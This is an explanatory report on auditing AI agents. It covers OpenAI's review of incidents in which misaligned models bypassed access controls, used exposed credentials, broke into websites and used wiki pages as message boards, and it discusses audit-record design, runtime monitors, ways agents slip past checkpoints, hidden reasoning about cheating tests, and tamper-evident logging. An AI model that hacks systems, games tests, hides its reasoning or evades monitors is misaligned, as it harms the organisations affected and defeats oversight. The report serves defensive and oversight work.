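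OpenAI says the review costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, three months would cost at least $45 million, or about 90 cents per gigabyte. Whether another company could expect similar costs depends partly on how much of the money goes on computing, staff or outside help. A smaller developer would have fewer records to search, but it would still have to build the tools and investigate each serious finding.

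On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations. It later said it had notified more than 100, a figure that covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, since "dozens" is vague. Neither is a final total, and the New South Wales discovery came after both.

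OpenAI publishes anonymised descriptions of what it finds and lets each organisation decide whether to identify itself. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the main categories. Models bypassed access controls, used login credentials or keys that others had left exposed, and inserted commands into websites. Some also posted material on outside sites, for example by using public wiki pages as message boards, which the owners had to clean up. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the July intrusion remains the most severe case it has identified.

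Press reports add details that OpenAI had not volunteered. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New York Times report that named the US Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report was based on security researchers and an unnamed person familiar with the events. OpenAI confirmed the incidents involving Commerce and the Commission but said it was still investigating the one involving Education. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, said an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website.

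thezvi also relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. This is a much weaker claim than tens of thousands of break-ins. A potential incident is a lead that somebody still has to check, and the figure covers two companies.

Another Guardian report cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the Medicare email, with people checking the final version. At the hearing, Kwon had said he did not think so but would check. Antena 3 reports that the Guardian had asked OpenAI for comment.

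OpenAI lets affected organisations decide on publication. Mackenzie Arnold, whom thezvi cites, argues that other incident-reporting regimes do not work this way, and that a company could pressure the organisations it has harmed to stay silent. Some confidentiality is reasonable while a vulnerability remains open, but if that confidentiality has no time limit, outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's findings with the affected organisations' own logs.

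### What a search of old logs needs

The logs must still exist when somebody has a reason to look. If a company deleted transcripts after 30 days, the Medicare run would have disappeared two days before 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack, so even an immediate halt to deletion would not have saved it. With a 60-day limit and no halt, the review would have found the run less than a week before its deletion. A 90-day limit would have preserved the Medicare run but, without a halt, would have erased the June run involving bushfire data before its discovery on 29 September.

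A company can lose fewer logs by suspending deletion as soon as it discovers one serious incident, before it knows what else to look for.

Late notice can also mean that the affected organisation has already deleted its evidence. An agency that keeps web server logs for 60 days would have none left from the day of the break-in if a warning arrived 83 days later. It would have to rely on the records of the company whose model broke in. Early notice, even with partial information, would at least let the agency preserve its logs while the investigation continues.

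Searchers also need a definition of an unauthorised action, and the four Australian cases in OpenAI's September statement show how difficult this can be:

| Organisation | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | A model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | A model used credentials that the public crime map supplies to every browser, and received internal settings and logs |
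| Victorian Department of Health | Agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Agents downloaded apparently public statistics, and separate attempts to bypass access controls failed |

The first case clearly involved unauthorised action. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says that whether the information should have been accessible depends on the health agency's policies, which a transcript may not contain. In the last case, the agents tried to break in but failed.

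OpenAI's criteria for notifying organisations include cases where models may have bypassed security controls or impaired a service, and cases where misaligned behaviour harmed a website. Searchers who counted every failed attempt would find more cases in the same logs than those who counted only harm. Failed attempts are worth recording because the model may have done the same thing as in a harmful case and been stopped only by the website's defences.

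No human team could read all the logs, so a practical approach is to filter them for signs such as exposed keys, server commands or refused requests, have AI models examine the matches, and give the most serious cases to people. Each stage can discard real cases, as OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack did.

A filter also flags some harmless runs. If it flagged one in 100,000, a search of a billion runs would produce about 10,000 false leads.

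### Why a count is not a rate

In September, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected model behaviour over the previous six months. The company said the reports described individual instances and were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

To turn a count into a rate, investigators need the number of runs they searched and the share of real cases their search catches. If they have removed the false leads, then

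estimated rate = confirmed cases ÷ (share of cases caught × runs searched).

Suppose a search of one million runs finds 100 confirmed cases. If the search catches 80% of real cases, there were about 125, or one in 8,000 runs. If it catches only 20%, there were about 500, or one in 2,000.

Dividing OpenAI's 100 organisations by its billions of runs would not give a valid rate of unauthorised actions, because one run may affect several organisations and many runs may affect the same one. The 100 also includes only organisations OpenAI had notified by late September, while the billions cover the whole review. The number of notices could rise because investigators are working faster, even if the models' behaviour has not changed.

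The share of missed cases is the hardest part to measure. Investigators could read a random sample of runs in full, including runs the filter passed over, but unauthorised actions may be very rare. If one run in 8,000 contained one, investigators would need to read about 24,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They could instead plant known examples in the logs and see how many the search finds, although planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

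Incidents that outsiders discover provide another way to test the company's search. If outside researchers found 20 incidents without the company's help and the search had already caught 15 of them, it would appear to catch about 75% of incidents. That estimate would probably be too high if outsiders mostly find incidents that leave obvious public traces, since the company may also find those more easily.

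Even an accurate rate for the old runs would not apply directly to new ones, because OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and its newer models may behave differently. To see whether the changes have worked, the company would have to apply the same definition and search to runs from before and after them, and check how many cases the search misses in each set.

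## What to record and how records support enforcement

Operators have to decide in advance what to log, because a later search can't find what the software never recorded. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, defines what an agent's records must contain. It also tests existing agent code, measures the delay that checking each action adds, and tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing.

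In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) had already proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging their activity, but they did not build an audit system. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed protected records that name the actor behind each entry. Nian and colleagues point out that these records cover events in a model's history, such as the start of extra training or the end of a deployment. They would help an auditor find out which model the refund shop was running, but not why it paid a particular customer.

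### Five conditions for an audit

Suppose a customer of the refund shop returns a $260 desk. The shop deducts a 10% restocking fee, so the correct refund is $234. The agent looks up the customer, the order, the refund policy and the eligible amount, then asks to refund the full $260. A check blocks the request. The agent asks for $234 instead, which needs an employee's approval because it is above $200. An employee approves it, and the payment goes through. The agent then tells the customer about the refund.

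An audit of this run should establish what the agent did (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it kept to the rules (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution) and how far the auditor can trust the evidence (evidence integrity). The terms in parentheses are Nian and colleagues' names for the matching properties of the records.

Action recoverability has two measures, coverage and record fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant events that the log contains. The desk run has eight relevant events: four lookups, two refund requests, an approval and a reply. A log that omits the refused request and the approval contains six of them, so its coverage is 75%. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions it contains. If each entry needs five fields but has only the tool's name, fidelity is 20%.

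Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, such as ordinary work, a refusal, a retry and an approval. A log with only the lookups and the successful payment would miss the refusal and the approval. The measures are the share of phases visible in the log and the amount of activity in the missing ones, since a missing phase may last one step or 1,000. A missing approval entry could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues leave the problem open.

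Policy checkability allows for three answers. The records may prove that the agent kept to a rule, prove that it broke the rule, or leave the question undecidable. If F is the set of fields that a rule needs and R is the set of fields in the relevant entries, the rule is decidable only if

F ⊆ R,

meaning that the log contains every field the rule needs. For the shop's approval rule, F includes the amount and the approval. The condition is a little too strict, because one fact is sometimes enough to prove a violation. If the same rule capped refunds at $500, a $600 refund would break it whether or not anybody had approved the payment.

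Attributing responsibility for an action depends on recovering the whole chain behind it. For the desk, that chain runs from the payment account to the refund tool, the agent and the customer, so a log that records only the account leaves out three of the four links.

Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, someone could change the records undetected. At the second, the storage accepts new entries but prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash chain links the entries so that changing one breaks the links after it. At the highest, the records also carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

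Under this scheme, an operator sets a minimum for each measure, and a run is auditable if its records meet every minimum. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums. A single average can mislead, because a log with 99% coverage may lack the one refund in dispute. The shop would do better to require complete records of payments and approvals and accept gaps in the records of harmless lookups.

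### Security flaws in existing agent code

To find out how far existing systems fall short, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit's results for six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit is a program that scans source code for security flaws. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

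These findings are indirect evidence about records. The scan did not measure any of the five properties. A refund tool that accepts any amount may still log every amount correctly, although Nian and colleagues argue that an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy logs. Five of the six projects come from papers published in 2023 or 2024, and Generative Agents simulates the daily lives of fictional characters, so the sample is weak evidence about agents that companies run today.

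Many findings may also be harmless. Agent Audit placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. A later version produced 680 findings when it scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw, and automatically dismissed 615 as likely false alarms. The scan report lists 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing human review. Most of the dismissed findings concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants to its plug-ins on purpose, so the other projects may have a lower share of false alarms.

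Nian and colleagues rated 11 published tests, tools and frameworks against the five properties and found that none covered all of them. Only two offered any protection against altered records. The ratings are based on what each publication describes, so they may understate what the software can do.

### The delay from checking each action

The evidence on delay comes from Aegis, a pre-execution check that intercepts a call as soon as the model produces it and pauses the agent (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). Aegis extracts all the text in the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies the operator's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed entry in each case.

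Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 calls through Aegis on a local installation. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, 8.1 and 20.8. The model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the customer with the desk would not notice about 50 extra milliseconds over six tool calls.

Other measurements also suggest that automatic checks can be fast. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond per call for typical rules in its own checkpoint. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a checkpoint inside an experimental operating system, where writing the audit entry took 0.73 microseconds. These figures exclude the time needed to reach a remote server. Human review takes far longer. Aegis waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, and the agent can do nothing else during that time.

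The accuracy test was narrower because Yuan and colleagues assembled its 48 attacks from known techniques, most of which Aegis's patterns were designed to catch. Aegis caught all 48, but even for attacks of the same kind, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. In a different test, the simple pattern filter in *Governed MCP* caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts. All six of Aegis's false alarms were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.

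None of the attacks resembled the $260 refund. Aegis's rules check the form and content of a call's arguments, so the shop could easily set a fixed limit of $500. But the correct amount for the desk depends on a lookup the agent made earlier.

### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes an auditor has only a finished document that several agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the auditor can still work out which agent wrote each passage. In the paper's method, each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how it chooses the next word. An auditor with the keys scores each stretch of text against every agent's key and looks for places where the best match changes.

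In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. The best method that did not rely on hidden signals assigned 73 to 77% correctly, and two AI models that simply read the text assigned 19 to 32% correctly.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcript and asked AI judges which agent had caused a failure. The judges identified the right agent in 22 to 24% of cases when they could use the hidden signals, and in 0 to 4% without them. With the original names, they were right in 35 to 54% of cases. The signals recovered some of the lost information, but the judges were often wrong even with the full transcript.

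The method works only if honest agents embed the signals in advance. Heavy rewriting weakens the signals, and the experiments did not cover attempts to forge or suppress them. At the refund shop, an auditor might learn which agent promised the customer $234, but the text could not prove that any agent had requested the payment.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that one research group built Agent Audit, Aegis and the hidden-signal method. They have not yet audited a complete working system against all five properties, and they examined no commercial agents. Their evidence that good records are feasible is stronger than their evidence that most deployed agents lack them.

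### A complete action record

For the desk refund, a complete record would include both requests:

| Field | Refused request | Approved request |
|---|---|---|
| Time of request | 14:02:11 | 14:02:19 |
| Run and step | Run 5121, step 5 | Run 5121, step 6, retry of step 5 |
| Agent | Refund agent, model version 3, instructions version 14 | Same |
| User | Customer 8830, signed in | Same |
| Authority in force | May refund this customer's orders up to $500; needs approval above $200 | Same |
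| Inputs relied on | Order 4417, refund policy version 6, eligible amount of $234 | Same, plus the reason for the refusal |
| Proposed action | Refund $260 to the original card | Refund $234 to the original card |
| Rule version | Refund rules, version 12 | Same |
| Decision | Refused: above the eligible amount | Held for approval, then allowed |
| Approver | None | Employee 27, at 14:06:40 |
| Result | No payment | Payment accepted at 14:06:42, with a reference number |

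Refused requests can also show a pattern across runs. If the agent asks for too large a refund in one run out of 100, the shop may have a confusing policy page. If it does so in every run, only the check is preventing constant overpayment, and a log of only successful refunds would not show the problem.

The record must show the authority and rule version that applied when the request was made. If the shop raises the approval limit to $300 the following week, an auditor who applies the new limit will wrongly conclude that the desk refund did not need approval.

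Software should log the request before it contacts the payment system and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the auditor will find a request without a result and know to look in the payment system's own log.

The inputs are harder to record accurately. Software can list what the agent had received by the time it acted, but it cannot determine which items influenced the decision. "Inputs relied on" therefore lists the inputs available, unless the rule itself used them.

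Investigators may also need information from outside the run. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of incidents into features of the system, conditions around it, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. They want developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. In one of their examples, a customer service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests stopped it from reading the customer's order history. A log that omitted failed lookups would make this look like the model's poor judgement.

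The software around the model can also keep information from reaching it. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages. Diagnosing such a case requires a log of both what the tool returned and what reached the model.

### What OpenTelemetry and Azure record

Many companies collect operational data using OpenTelemetry, an open standard that lets different monitoring products read the same records. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The shop could use these spans to reconstruct the order of the agent's lookups and refund requests and measure how long each took.

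Approvals and refusals are harder to record in a standard way. The monitoring company Honeycomb lists nine types of operation for agent spans, including chatting, retrieving information and executing a tool. None is specific to approving or refusing an action. The shop could add its own fields, but another company's audit software would not automatically recognise them.

The conventions were also still in development in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026), which reports that one release had renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that existing software should keep using the older version by default. An auditor who searches logs from two systems may therefore need to look for the same fact under two names.

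Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud services, records more of what an audit needs. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* documents nine types of event:

| Event types | Contents |
|---|---|
| AgentToolExecution, AgentAzCliExecution | Tool calls with their inputs and outputs, and commands run on Azure |
| ApprovalDecision | A person's approval or rejection of a proposed action |
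| AgentHandoff, MetaAgent | Transfers between agents and decisions about which agent should act |
| ModelGeneration | The model used and the number of tokens it read and wrote |
| AgentExecution, AgentResponse | The start and end of a session, and replies to the user |
| IncidentActivitySnapshot | The state of an incident and whether the agent worked autonomously or under review |

Each tool call produces one entry when it starts and another when it ends, and the two share an identifier. Every event also has a trace identifier, so an auditor can follow a request from the user's message to the reply.

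The documentation does not list the fields of an approval event, so it is unclear whether the log names the approver. It also describes no event for an action that an automatic rule has refused, and no field for the rule's version. If the desk's log had only the documented fields, it would probably show the $234 payment and that it was approved, but not which version of the refund rules required the approval.

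AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends an even shorter list of fields in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*: the time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome. These are enough to search for unusual runs, but a shop that recorded only these fields could not test its approval rule.

### How software applies a rule to a record

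A rule can decide whether to allow an action using the same fields that an auditor reviews afterwards. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that receives every tool call from an agent. The gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine (a program that evaluates rules) and logs the engine's decision. The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments. For example, a command that changes how many copies of a service are running can shut the service down by setting that number to zero.

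The engine also uses the earlier steps to check the desk refund. It searches the same run for an eligibility result for order 4417 and compares the requested amount with it. It rejects a request for $260 based on that comparison. A request for $234 is above $200, so the engine searches for an approval of that amount for that order and holds the request if it finds none.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems built to check such histories. VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one tool call to another, and SEAgent searches for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions. These systems can apply rules across several calls only if they observe all of those calls.

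Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only stop the program can enforce only rules called safety properties. If a run a₁, a₂, a₃, … breaks a safety property, there is some step aₙ after which nothing the program does can repair the breach, so every run beginning a₁, …, aₙ also breaks it. The monitor has to stop the program before that step.

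"At most three refused actions per session" is a safety property. The monitor counts refusals and, if a fourth action fails the check, ends the session instead of refusing again. The monitor needs only the current count, but an auditor who wants to know why the agent kept trying needs the full record of each attempt. The rule also depends on how the organization defines a session, because an agent that can start a new one is allowed three more refusals.

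No finite log can prove a violation of the rule "every request is eventually answered", because an answer could still arrive however long a customer has waited. If the rule adds a 24-hour deadline, an auditor can find the moment it was broken. But a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the deadline, because stopping the agent does not produce an answer.

Schneider's result limits what such a monitor can do. Even to enforce a safety property, the monitor must see the action in time and be able to prevent it. Some rules also concern more than one run. For example, a shop may require the agent to offer the same refund whatever the customer's name, but an auditor can't tell from a single transcript what the agent would have offered somebody else. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule, that the agent must not see the customer's name until it has calculated the amount.

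*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as stop a program. Suppose the shop wants every refund to have a matching stock entry for the returned item. When the agent requests the refund, it has not yet broken the rule, since the stock entry may follow. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either allow the refund without knowing whether the entry will follow or stop a run that might have been correct. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the refund until the agent makes the stock entry, then release both.

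Such a monitor could also insert a standard message and pass the case to an employee, which would ensure that every customer gets an answer but not that the answer is useful. Holding actions also causes problems when the agent needs their results. For example, if the agent must quote the payment's reference number in the stock entry, it cannot make the entry until the monitor releases the refund.

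When a monitor edits an agent's action, the record needs both the action the agent proposed and the one that took effect, along with the rule the monitor applied. If the monitor changes a payment from $260 to $234 and logs only the final payment, an auditor will think the agent asked for the right amount.

### Whether blocking matters more than auditing

One objection to spending effort on audit records is that they do not prevent harm, so developers should concentrate on blocking bad actions. A record of a wrong refund does not return the money. OpenAI's alert of 27 June did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, because staff let the evaluation continue.

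Nian and colleagues reply that one checkpoint can both block and record. They add that operators need to explain blocked actions, trace allowed ones and know who made an exception. Aegis supports the practical part of this reply, since its check takes 8.3 milliseconds and it writes a signed record of each decision. The shop therefore does not have to choose between blocking and recording to save time.

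Auditing also finds problems that the rules don't cover. An agent could avoid the $200 approval limit by splitting the desk refund into two payments of $117. Each payment would pass the check, but an auditor could notice the pair and propose a limit on the total refund for each order. The shop could then enforce the new limit before the next payment. Blocking still matters more when the shop already knows an action is wrong and couldn't reverse it afterwards.

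But if a system relies on one checkpoint, an agent that gets around it escapes both the check and the record. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not cover calls made outside the software it monitors. If an agent can run its own programs, a checkpoint may cover the command that starts a program but not the requests the program then sends. Network restrictions and the payment system's own log provide protection and evidence when an agent bypasses the checkpoint.

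The shop must also decide what happens when the checkpoint cannot write to its log. If payments continue during a storage fault, they go unrecorded, but holding them stops all refunds. Holding payments while still allowing simple lookups would protect the most important records.

### The case against recording everything

A full record can be very large. In an example from Microsoft, a model reads 29,828 tokens and writes 871 in a single call. At about four characters per token, a million such calls would produce roughly 120 gigabytes of text, 97% of it input. Much of that input may repeat earlier messages, because an agent often rereads its history at each step. The shop could store each message once and refer to it in later entries.

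Finding anything in the logs is often a bigger problem than storing them. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry moved away from recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced too many events to search and connect easily. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. The shop would then have to classify approvals and payments as compliance records, or it might delete them before a late complaint arrives.

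Protecting personal data is a stronger reason to leave things out of the log. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, operators must opt in to recording messages, system instructions and tool definitions. If the shop keeps the default settings, its log will omit customers' private messages, along with any false promise the agent made in its reply.

AWS recommends removing personal details before storing a log, so that people who later open it cannot see them. But removing too much can make a rule impossible to check. If the shop deletes both the customer's name and the card details, an auditor cannot tell whether the refund went to the original card. Replacing each with a consistent code would let the auditor make the comparison without seeing the details. The shop could also keep the full conversation for 90 days and the coded action record for several years.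 Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with privacy law, but do not work out how to reconcile the two.

Reasoning text is sensitive too, and its value as evidence is uncertain. It can reveal a plan, as when an OpenAI agent wrote about cheating in an evaluation by skipping software tests. But Ezell and colleagues also report a finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide the behaviour, so an auditor cannot treat innocent reasoning as proof that the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent writes the "reason for the decision" that AWS recommends logging, that text needs similar caution, and the log should label it as the agent's own explanation.

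Investigators can sometimes test an explanation by running the agent again. Suppose they suspect that the agent asked for $260 because the order contained an old note reading "always refund in full". They could repeat the run 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent asked for $260 in 30 of the runs with the note and two of the runs without it, the note probably mattered, regardless of what the agent had written. To run this test, the shop needs the same model, instructions and tool replies.

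## Making altered logs detectable

A complete record of the desk refund helps an auditor only if nobody has changed it since. Suppose the shop's check had failed and the agent had refunded $260 when the correct sum was $234. An employee could hide the mistake by changing $260 to $234 in the stored record. Comparing the record with the payment system's log would reveal that change, but not a change to the record of an eligibility check.

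*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that makes such changes detectable. It links each record to the one before it and regularly posts a short summary to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can easily rewrite. The prototype uses mathematical tools much older than AI agents and is meant for disputes in which the agent's operator might want to alter the log.

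### Linking records with hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The flight recorder uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

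Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is record number i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. With a fixed starting value h₀, three records give

h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃).

A change to e₂ changes h₂. Since h₂ is part of the input to h₃, h₃ changes as well, and so does every later hash in a longer log.

For example, a toy hash function could start at 0 and, for each refund, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount in dollars and keep the last two digits.

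| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 | 72 | $72 | 72 |
| 2 | $260 | 64 | $234 | 38 |
| 3 | $15 | 63 | $15 | 81 |

If the employee changes only the second amount, an auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 38 where the log has 64. If the employee also changes the 64 to 38, the third hash no longer matches. The toy function would be useless in practice, because a refund of $360 also gives 64. SHA-256 makes it infeasible to find such a substitute.

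But the employee can also recompute every later hash, which makes the whole log consistent. The auditor will then notice the change only by comparing the log's last hash, 81, with a copy of the original last hash, 63, that the employee could not reach.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a way to prevent this recomputation. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine and uses it to compute an authentication code for each entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest key and cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys, which are needed to forge codes for earlier entries. The flight recorder's chain has no such key, so it depends on the hashes stored externally.

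### Proving that a log contains one record

To check an early record against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash in between. A Merkle tree shortens this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the tree has two hashes in the middle and one at the top, the root:

m₁₂ = H(H(e₁) || H(e₂)), m₃₄ = H(H(e₃) || H(e₄)), root = H(m₁₂ || m₃₄).

To check e₃, an auditor who has the root needs e₃, m₁₂ and the hash of e₄ from the log keeper. The auditor computes m₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with the root they already have. A log of four records requires two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million records is just under 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

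In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* adapted Merkle trees to growing logs. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present in a log of 80 million events, while a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their design can also prove that today's log still contains everything yesterday's did. Without this proof, a dishonest log keeper could show different histories on different days, each internally consistent.

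Short proofs make frequent checks practical. These checks are essential because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, nobody will detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, however well it is built.

### How the flight recorder works

The flight recorder intercepts each tool call and creates an event with much the same contents as the desk refund's action record. It leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and can expose private or proprietary information, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

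The recorder writes the event in a standard format that always turns the same content into the same bytes. Ordinary formats may order fields or write numbers differently, which would change the hash even though the information was the same.

The recorder then separates the full content, called the payload, from a short event record. The event record holds the payload's hash, the previous record's hash, the time, the tool's name and similar details. The shop can encrypt each payload with a separate key and store the encrypted payload elsewhere.

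After a set number of events, 100 in the main tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from the event records. It combines the tree's root, Mₜ, with the summary of the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁).

A separate component signs a transaction and stores Rₜ on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous summary. Creating a digital signature requires a private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Aegis signs every record, whereas the prototype signs once per batch, so the prototype's signature identifies the account that stored Rₜ but does not prove that employee 27 approved the desk refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend signing each approval separately.

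*Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, describes a test in which the researchers removed four records from a signed bundle and updated the list of hashes to match. The bundle still failed verification, because anyone can recompute a hash but only the holder of the private key can produce the signature.

To verify the $260 refund, an auditor would go through these steps:

1. Obtain the event record, the seven hashes that link it to the root of its 100-event batch, and a reference to the deposit.
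2. Compute Mₜ, combine it with the previous summary, and compare the result with the Rₜ on the blockchain.
3. Check that each deposit's pointer matches the deposit before it, so that no batch is missing.
4. To read the contents, obtain the key for that one payload, decrypt it and compare its hash with the one in the event record.

The first three steps show that the record has not changed since the deposit, without revealing what the customer wrote. The auditor must also know which blockchain account belongs to the shop. Otherwise somebody could present a different history deposited from another account.

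### Speed, storage and detection

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the version before. They ran them on simulated workloads of up to 10,000 events, 30 times each, on a single computer.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | 272 |
| Structured fields | 6.0 microseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 476 |
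| Hash chain added | 48.2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 477 |
| Merkle tree added | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 |
| External deposit added | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 |

Compared with plain logging, the full version adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's summary gives the overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those totals include the plain logging. The median also doesn't reflect the last event in each batch of 100, which takes around 30 milliseconds because the software has to prepare and sign a deposit. Averaged over the batch, that is roughly 0.3 milliseconds per event, which is still negligible next to the model's response time. The figures exclude communication with the blockchain, which a working system could handle in the background.

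A replay of five real coding-agent runs showed a similar pattern, with about 14 microseconds added per event. Those runs contained only 38 events and no approvals.

To test detection, the researchers attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They edited an event, deleted one, swapped two, or built a "fork", an alternative history that branches off from the real one.

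| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | External deposit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later record contained its hash. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

These percentages measure whether the code works as intended, since detection follows from the mathematics once the right hashes are in place. They also overstate how well the methods in the middle columns would work against a capable intruder, because the tested edits and deletions left the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who controls the machine can recompute those hashes, which turns the edit into a fork, and only the external deposit exposed forks.

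The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned just that entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves. The shop could get this benefit without using hashes.

### Missing events and false entries

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which a firm's agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and chained and passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same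 account.

Hashes and signatures on the agent's log cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose the agent sent an unapproved email in March and left it out of the log. The log, hashes and signatures would be the same as if it had never sent the email, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot conclude that the agent followed the rule every time. Zhao gives a short proof of this and notes that one unapproved email is enough to disprove the firm's claim that a person approved every email, but proving the claim requires independent evidence that no unapproved emails exist.

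Hashes also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of the coding agent aider, then modified the software to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Unmodified software can leave gaps too. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified and found that, with one model, the records of 19 of 28 runs looked complete but were missing calls.

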